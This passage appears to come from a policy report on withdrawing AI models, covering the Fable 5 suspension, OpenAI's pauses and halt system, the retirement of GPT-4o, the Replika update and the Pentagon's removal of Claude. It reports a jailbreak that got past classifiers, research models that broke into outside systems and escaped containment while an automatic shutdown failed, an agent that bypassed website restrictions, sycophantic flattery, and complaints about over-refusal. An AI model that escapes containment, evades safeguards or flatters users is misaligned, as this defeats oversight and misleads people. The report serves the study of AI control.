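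The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no way to sort its users, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off all of them. The partial return of Mythos 5 avoided this problem because the Commerce Department approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff. A restriction on some users became a temporary prohibition for everyone largely because nobody had prepared a list of approved organisations beforehand.

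### How dangerous was Fable 5?

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

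Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed no capability that other public models lacked. It later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If so, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

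These tests showed what one jailbreak had achieved, but the government also had reason to worry about later ones, because Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but that someone probably would eventually. A short suspension can be sensible under such uncertainty, provided the government uses the time to learn.

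It is unclear how much the government knew when it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at the center tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

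### What the shutdown achieved and what it cost

The models had been available for only about three days when the order came, and stopping them took less than five hours.

The shutdown cut off every customer from both models, and none had a copy to fall back on. If Anthropic's tests were right, it did much less to limit access to the abilities in the Amazon report, because anyone could get the same help from models that stayed online.

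Much of the harm fell on customers. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that called the model, reroute or disable it, and check that any replacement met their contracts, internal policies and industry rules. Mythos 5's users lost a tool for protecting software, and even those on the approved list waited two weeks to get it back. The damage would probably have been greater if Fable 5 had been on the market for a year instead of three days, since few customers can have reorganised their work around it in that time. Opus 4.8 was also immediately available as a substitute, which limited the disruption.

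The shutdown could not retrieve anything the models had already produced. Users kept the code and advice they had received, and anyone who had learned of a weakness in someone else's software still knew about it. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Such records can help a provider warn the owner of vulnerable software, who can then repair it, but they may be gone by the time a slower harm is discovered.

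### Complaints after the return

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming, which then went to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted the same trade-off as a regulator who lowers the cutoff on a safety test, but for single requests instead of whole systems.

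Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse, refusing basic biology questions and restricting more coding tasks. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's description of the new classifier. The biology complaints are harder to attribute to the settlement with the government, because the new classifier dealt with cybersecurity and Fable 5 had blocked some questions about biological research since its launch. These were users' impressions and do not establish how much performance fell. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later update to the biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms.

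Other users objected to the price. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions until 7 July, for up to half of the weekly usage limit, and then charge for it separately. It extended subscribers' access to 12 July.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

A developer can also prepare to stop a model before the public uses it. OpenAI did this in 2026 after several of its models got out of control during research. In July, its models broke into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release.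 Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

OpenAI also changed how it responds when a monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. Croy objected to Collingridge that nobody knows early on what it will cost to keep a technology correctable, but OpenAI could at least estimate this part of the cost.

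The arrangements failed on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and planned to resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

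OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the models also stop if the system fails. On 20 September, a working halt of this kind could have ended the run in under 19 minutes instead of about two hours and 48 minutes, if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to intervene.

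### When hosting is enough

Switching off a hosted model can limit the harm when its safeguards fail, but only if someone notices the harm in time, has the authority to act and uses it, and if nobody has stolen the weights. The ability to switch a model off is therefore not enough reason for governments to allow every hosted model with safeguards.

Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak within days, but other problems take longer to reach the people who could respond. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities didn't learn of it until September. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, may go unnoticed.

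The Commerce Department's legal authority in the Fable 5 case was uncertain. It relied on a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that it had never used before, according to an expert consulted by Reuters. Other export control specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. Four members of the House of Representatives questioned Lutnick about this in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and asked what criteria Anthropic had to meet to restore access and who would decide. Anthropic disputed the order's merits but obeyed it. A provider that went to court instead might keep its model online for months.

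Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law with a transparent and fair process. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Regulators had no agreed trigger for action in June, and an agreed score could give them one.

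A provider can always stop its own model, but it may not want to. Anthropic, already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico reporting that Bove cites. OpenAI has promised to halt development of any model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused many research tasks but continued others under stricter controls.

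If someone stole the weights, the provider could shut down its service, but its customers would lose the model while the thief kept it. Anthropic's classifiers are separate systems, so someone who stole only Fable 5's weights would get the model without them, and could remove much of its safety training by fine-tuning. The need for expensive hardware would limit the number of users. The thief might also keep the copy secret, which would limit use further but make the theft harder to discover. Switching off public access does not protect the weights, because they remain on the servers, so security has to be in place before anyone tries to steal them.

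These conditions compound, as the two-period example based on Gans's model shows. At a 30% probability of harm, full release has an expected payoff of 0.43 if the planner can certainly stop a harmful system after the first period, and −0.38 if nobody can stop it. If the chance of stopping it is s, the payoff is

−0.38 + 0.81s,

which is positive only if s is above about 47%. Suppose that timely notice, legal authority, willingness to act and secure weights each have an independent 80% chance. All four then hold only 41% of the time, and the planner should not release even a hosted model. If each chance is 90%, all four hold 66% of the time, and release has an expected payoff of about 0.15. The calculation treats a theft as if everyone went on using the harmful model. That is too pessimistic if the thief is a small group with modest aims, and too optimistic if the thief can do more damage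 than all the ordinary users together.

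## User dependence: the retirement of GPT-4o

Anthropic's customers had only three days to get used to Fable 5 before they lost it. People had used GPT-4o for more than a year when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025. Many protested, and OpenAI began restoring the model within days. Removing a hosted model is technically easy, but people had come to rely on this one, and OpenAI took another six months to retire it from ChatGPT.

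### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had already reversed one change to GPT-4o that spring, an update that made the model overly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

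OpenAI had not tested the update specifically for flattery. A small group of users tried it before release and seemed to like it, and the company gave their reaction more weight than the doubts of some expert testers. The training had also rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. User approval is a poor safety test because people can enjoy flattery that is bad for them.

### Removal, return and retirement

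GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no transition period, so the old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5.

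The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Three days later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o despite known weaknesses. Shortly before launching GPT-5, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports a comparison by mental health experts, in which an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the gap in everyday use may be different.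 *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that people may fight the removal of a model designed to be emotionally attuned to them, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that its newer models offered the warmth, creative help and choice of personality that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and 0.1% of that is about 700,000 people. The share among paying subscribers was presumably higher, since free users could not select the model.

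According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and software developers can still reach it through the API. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available to developers dates from November 2024.

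### How people come to depend on a model

Some people depended on GPT-4o for their work and others were emotionally attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts that 381 accounts published between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Another user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

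Wu studied 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and used an AI model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Another 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history. (A post could count towards two reasons.)

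Both samples consist of people who joined a public protest, so they cannot show how common such feelings were. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be roughly a million people, although OpenAI cautioned that such rare signs are hard to measure.

Dependence has several parts, and they do not all fade at the same rate:

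- **Habit** probably fades fastest, because another chatbot can take over most of the same tasks once the user has adjusted to it.
- **Emotional attachment** builds up gradually as people confide in a chatbot, and may take months to fade. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement and then gradually declined, but people may stop posting long before they stop missing the model.
- **Lost practice** does not come back with time alone. Someone who has let a chatbot write every difficult letter has to start writing them again, and professional skills can take much longer to rebuild.
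- **Stored history** does not fade, but a provider can transfer it. OpenAI moved old conversations to newer models, which preserved the text but not the way GPT-4o would have replied.

### When a companion app changes

The best evidence on losing an AI companion comes from Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users worldwide without warning, just as an order about some Fable 5 users changed that product for all of them.

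De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from roughly a quarter of all posts to 38%. Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The negative mood lasted almost without a break until the data end at the close of February, and may have lasted longer. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

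A fivefold rise in the share of mental health posts is worrying, but it is based on few posts and a crude word search. Upset users may also have been more likely to post. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, and found that only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles. In 32 of these, users blamed the changes to Replika.

They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their old companion on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 among people whose imagined companion stayed the same and 51 among those whose companion turned cold. An option to restore the old companion reduced the average for a cold companion to 39, a modest effect (0.44 standard deviations) that removed only about a quarter of the extra mourning. When the companion stayed the same, the option raised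 mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

Users can experience even an improvement as a loss. In another experiment, 302 users responded to imagined updates to an AI companion. An update that only made the companion better with language raised mourning from 14 to 21. If the improved companion could also be in love with hundreds of other users, the figure was 40. Reactions to real updates could be milder or worse, but these results suggest that a developer cannot prevent distress just by replacing a model with a more capable one.

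A complete shutdown leaves users without even an altered companion. Lai describes Jaime Banks's study of the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others grieved as if someone had died. Few of the #Keep4o posts that Lai read discussed moving elsewhere, because their writers saw the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o.

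### Companions and loneliness

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

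Companion use is correlated with loneliness. Chatbots may make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends, lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, or both. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a research summary on a wellbeing app's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. In short experiments, though, a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A ban could therefore take away a source of comfort even if heavy use is harmful in the long run.

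### The four questions

OpenAI and Replika could quickly and almost completely stop what they wanted to stop. The harm to users varied much more.

| Question | April 2025 update | August 2025 removal | February 2026 retirement | Replika, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast? | OpenAI took about five days from first release to full rollback. | Each account lost GPT-4o when it received GPT-5. | OpenAI gave 15 days' notice. | Users had no warning. |
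| How completely? | All users returned to the earlier version. | Paying users regained the model within five days, and API access never stopped. | GPT-4o left ChatGPT, with a delay for some organisations. Some API access continues. | The feature disappeared worldwide, then returned for earlier users. |
| At whose cost? | OpenAI did the repair work. | Users lost a work tool or a companion, and OpenAI had to reverse its decision. | The remaining users had to adapt or leave. | Users suffered distress, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3%. |
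| What harm remained? | Some users may have acted on bad advice. | Free users did not get the model back, and some users lost trust in OpenAI. | Some users still missed the model. | Users who joined later could not restore the feature. |

In April, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that people had used for only a few days and restored one they already knew. In August it removed the familiar version. Collingridge's dilemma usually plays out over decades, but GPT-4o became entrenched in 15 months.

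### Limits before adoption, or notice before retirement

One response to dependence is to limit a product before millions of people rely on it. A regulator could, for example, bar minors from using romantic AI companions or require developers to test for emotional reliance before release. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. But dependence takes months to form, so a short test measures only its early signs. A brief trial with users in April 2025 even gave a misleading result. A third of young people already use AI as a companion, so a new limit would also take something away from existing users unless it exempted them.

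The alternative is to allow the product and plan its retirement. After the GPT-4o protests, OpenAI gave longer notice before retiring some models. According to its *Model release notes*, users had 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. For GPT-4o, individual subscribers had 15 days, while organisations with customised chatbots had 64. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

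Advance notice probably helps more with work than with grief. A business can use the time to test a replacement and rewrite its instructions, but an attached user may spend it dreading the retirement. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the August change in words such as "forced" also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Only 31 posts used such strong language, so the evidence is weak. Expressions of grief showed no similar pattern. More notice might therefore have reduced anger at OpenAI without making the loss much less painful.

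For a general-purpose assistant, planned retirement seems the better default, because most users can switch and only a small minority seem to become strongly attached. Early limits make more sense for products designed to create attachment, especially among children, because developers can foresee the dependence and withdrawing the product later would hurt people who used it as intended.

### Can withdrawal injure people?

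The Replika evidence makes it likely that withdrawal can cause distress, and some users may be at risk of more serious harm. None of these studies of Replika and GPT-4o compared users' clinical health before and after a withdrawal, so the number of serious injuries is unknown. Continued use can also be harmful. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* notes that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

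The two-period example based on Gans's model can include injuries from withdrawal. Suppose that taking a harmful system away costs w per unit of use. At a 30% probability of harm, full release then has an expected payoff of

0.43 − 0.27w.

The planner should start with a partial release if w is between about 1.1 and 1.9, and release nothing if w is higher. But if people are already using a system that has proved harmful, the planner should withdraw it as long as w is below 3, the net loss from another period of use. When w is between about 1.9 and 3, the planner should therefore not release the system, but should withdraw it if someone else has released it and it proves harmful.

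The harm of withdrawing a system is therefore a stronger argument for limiting it early than against banning it later. The example understates the case for a later ban because it counts only one further period of harm, and people might otherwise use the system for years. Waiting also tends to make withdrawal more painful, because existing users grow more attached and new ones join.

A regulator can reduce the injury from withdrawing a product by closing it to new users first and giving existing users time to leave. Replika ended up making a similar distinction when it restored erotic role play only for earlier users. Gradual closure works for slow harms such as growing isolation. But if a chatbot is encouraging people to hurt themselves, gradual closure leaves the most attached users exposed, so the provider should move them to a safer model at once and offer them human support.

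## Removing AI from an institution

An institution that has built an AI model into its work has more to undo than one person who uses a chatbot. Its staff may reach the model through many connected programs, some of which belong to other companies, and the institution often cannot remove the model until it has a replacement. In 2026, the US Defense Department had to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its systems after banning it.

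### The order to remove Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The department got the model through other companies' platforms, and contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The Maven Smart System, military intelligence and targeting software from the data company Palantir, used Claude. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

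Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress had created the power to make such designations in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.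 The bar took effect at once, although the department gave itself up to six months to move to another supplier. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave all its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

### Both sides' reasons

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed in court that it could not do this, because it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Michael also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits.

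Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on broader grounds, arguing that the military cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over some lawful uses of it.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Anthropic's limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract, and the company could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

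The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but she left the department free to choose another supplier. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second statute, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration as a security risk.

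On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

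The six-month phase-out is hard to reconcile with Michael's first argument. If Anthropic could have switched Claude off during a battle, another six months of use would have been reckless. The phase-out fits the second argument better, since a deployed copy does not change and the department could refuse updates. But Michael was also still negotiating, and on 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

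### How far the removal got

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Some agencies acted before they knew what they would lose. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

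The military took much longer. US forces reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran after the ban (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

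On 10 September Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier, he said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

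If the department kept to Michael's schedule, the removal took seven months and was complete or nearly complete. Anthropic could not have sped up the removal. In June the company switched off Fable 5 worldwide in under five hours, but it had no such control over the copies on military systems.

Contractors and Anthropic bore much of the cost. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and would have to re-engineer products to keep their military business. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The department also had to pay its own staff and suppliers to make the switch.

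It is harder to tell what harm remained. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He and Sankar both had an interest in describing the change as painless, since Michael was in charge of it and Palantir sells Maven. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about the ban's effects, because the official attributed the difference to features missing from the military's general AI platform, such as the ability to build agents. Some traces of Claude will remain after its removal, because contractors had used it to help make products that the government still owns.

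### Why integration makes removal expensive

Contracts are one of the first obstacles. A contractor that has promised the government a product containing Claude still owes the product after a ban. The removal order covered all current and future defence contracts, so contractors had to find every place where they used Claude, including in their suppliers' products.

Engineers then have to change the connected software. They will have written instructions for a particular model, linked it to databases and built further steps around the format of its answers. Scientific American explains that engineers have to remove these links piece by piece. A replacement model may accept the same requests but answer them differently, so they must test each link again.

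On classified networks, the replacement also needs security approval. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret clearance took 18 months, and the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. One expert told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. An institution that hasn't approved a second model in advance must either wait for approval or work without a model.

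Staff also have to adjust. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have worked with one for months learn which answers to check. With a new model they may check the wrong things, so they need retraining. For a while they will probably work more slowly or miss more errors.

The Pentagon had little left to do after that, because it replaced one model with several others. An institution that wants to stop using AI altogether must also bring back its older procedures. A welfare office, for example, would need its old forms, work schedules and supervisors again. It would also need enough staff to judge applications, and some of them may have lost that skill or never learned it.

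### Skill at Polish colonoscopy centres

Some evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade quickly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors did without this help once they had become used to it.

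Four centres in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so doctors could not choose the easy cases to do without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
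|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). If AI caused the whole drop, then of every 1,000 patients examined without AI, about 60 had adenomas that doctors missed but would previously have found.

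The study shows only an association, so AI may not be the whole cause. The centres did 74% more examinations in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it. Since AI has raised detection in most trials, this suggests something besides the doctors' skill had changed.

The 19 doctors were also experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Trainees who learn with AI from the start have less skill to lose, but they might never become good at working without it. The researchers did not take AI away and follow the doctors afterwards, so the study cannot show whether or how soon their skill would return.

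If the effect is real, a hospital that withdraws AI will do worse for a time than if it had never introduced AI. A few days of practice without AI may not prevent this. After the four centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. That is far more unassisted practice than most institutions would arrange, yet the doctors' detection rate fell.

This kind of harm also complicates the four questions. A hospital can switch the software off completely in seconds, at little cost to the supplier. But patients are harmed if doctors then miss more adenomas, and some of those patients may learn only years later that they have cancer.

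### The House chairs' case for acting early

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

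A company can stop a copy of a model on its own server at any time, so the chairs' warning is about how long it takes to find and replace every use of the model. The Pentagon, one of the largest organisations in the world, moved about 90% of its classified work in a little over six months, despite unusually strict approval rules. Most private companies need no approval for classified systems. An estimate of several years therefore seems too long for a company that knows where it uses a model and has a good substitute.

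Irreversibility is more plausible for the economy as a whole. The Pentagon had an order from the top, a deadline and a known supplier, and rich competitors were eager to take over the work. Anyone can download open weights without signing a contract, so a company may not know that a product it buys contains a Chinese model. Companies that have fine-tuned a model would have to repeat the work on another one, possibly with worse results. Thousands of companies would also have to make these changes at once, many without a specialist on staff.

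The Pentagon case also supports the chairs. Hegseth banned Claude after contractors had built it into their products, and they paid for work that an earlier decision would have spared them. The department itself kept using Claude, which it called a security risk, because it had no replacement ready. A ban on something already in wide use tends to come with a long phase-out, which leaves people exposed to the danger that justified the ban.

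But an early ban would deprive companies of cheaper or better models for as long as it lasted, even if no danger ever appeared. The Pentagon dispute also shows that a government can call a supplier a security risk for contested reasons. Two courts examined much the same events and reached opposite conclusions. If the evidence against a model is equally weak, many companies may lose a useful tool without any benefit.

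### Exit plans and second suppliers

An exit plan lets an institution use a model while keeping the ability to leave it. A good plan would include:

- a current list of every program and contract that depends on the model, including those of suppliers
- a second model from another company, with its security approval done and its connections tested
- a duty on the supplier to help with the handover
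- a written procedure for working without AI, and enough trained people to carry it out

The Pentagon had little of this in February 2026. Michael later said that relying on only one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and the department now uses several suppliers. It had to look for them in a hurry, and by April generals were calling small defence AI companies, as Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. If the department had approved a second model a year earlier, it could have skipped months of testing. Amodei's offer to help with the transition would also have been worth more as a contract term, since an offer can lapse when a dispute turns bitter.

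A simple calculation shows when such a plan can replace a ban. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of discovering that it must remove a model, and that the model then does damage at a rate of *h* per year until it is gone. If removal takes two years, each year of use carries an expected loss of

0.1 × 2 × *h* = 0.2*h*.

If an exit plan cuts removal to six months, the expected loss falls to 0.05*h*. Now suppose the model is worth 0.1*h* a year more to the company than the best permitted alternative. Without a plan, the company should avoid the model. With one, it should use the model as long as the plan costs less than 0.05*h* a year. (The calculation leaves out the cost of the removal work itself, which a plan should also reduce.)

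In terms of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an exit plan lowers the chance that a sector cannot switch back. But companies may underinvest in these plans because some of the damage from a slow removal falls on their customers. A government could make a tested plan a condition of its contracts, much as it already requires security approval.

A second supplier helps only if its model does not have the same fault. The Pentagon could replace Claude because it objected to the supplier, Anthropic. If all large language models had misread intelligence reports in the same way, ChatGPT and Grok would have been no better, and the department would have needed analysts who could do the work themselves. The Polish results suggest that maintaining those people's skills may be the hardest part of an exit plan.

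An exit plan also does not help much against sudden damage. If an attacker uses a hidden flaw in a model to shut down a power grid, removing the model the next day will not undo the blackout. The chairs' proposal is therefore strongest for sensitive infrastructure, provided there is good reason to suspect such a flaw. For a company that uses a Chinese model to answer routine customer questions, a tested exit plan would probably be enough.

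## Open weights: the Kimi models and the 2026 dispute over a ban

An organisation that uses an exit plan to stop relying on a model cannot take published weights away from everyone else who has them. US officials faced this problem in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. The officials considered restrictions that could have amounted to a ban. No general ban followed, and by November Moonshot had published a more capable successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

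### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

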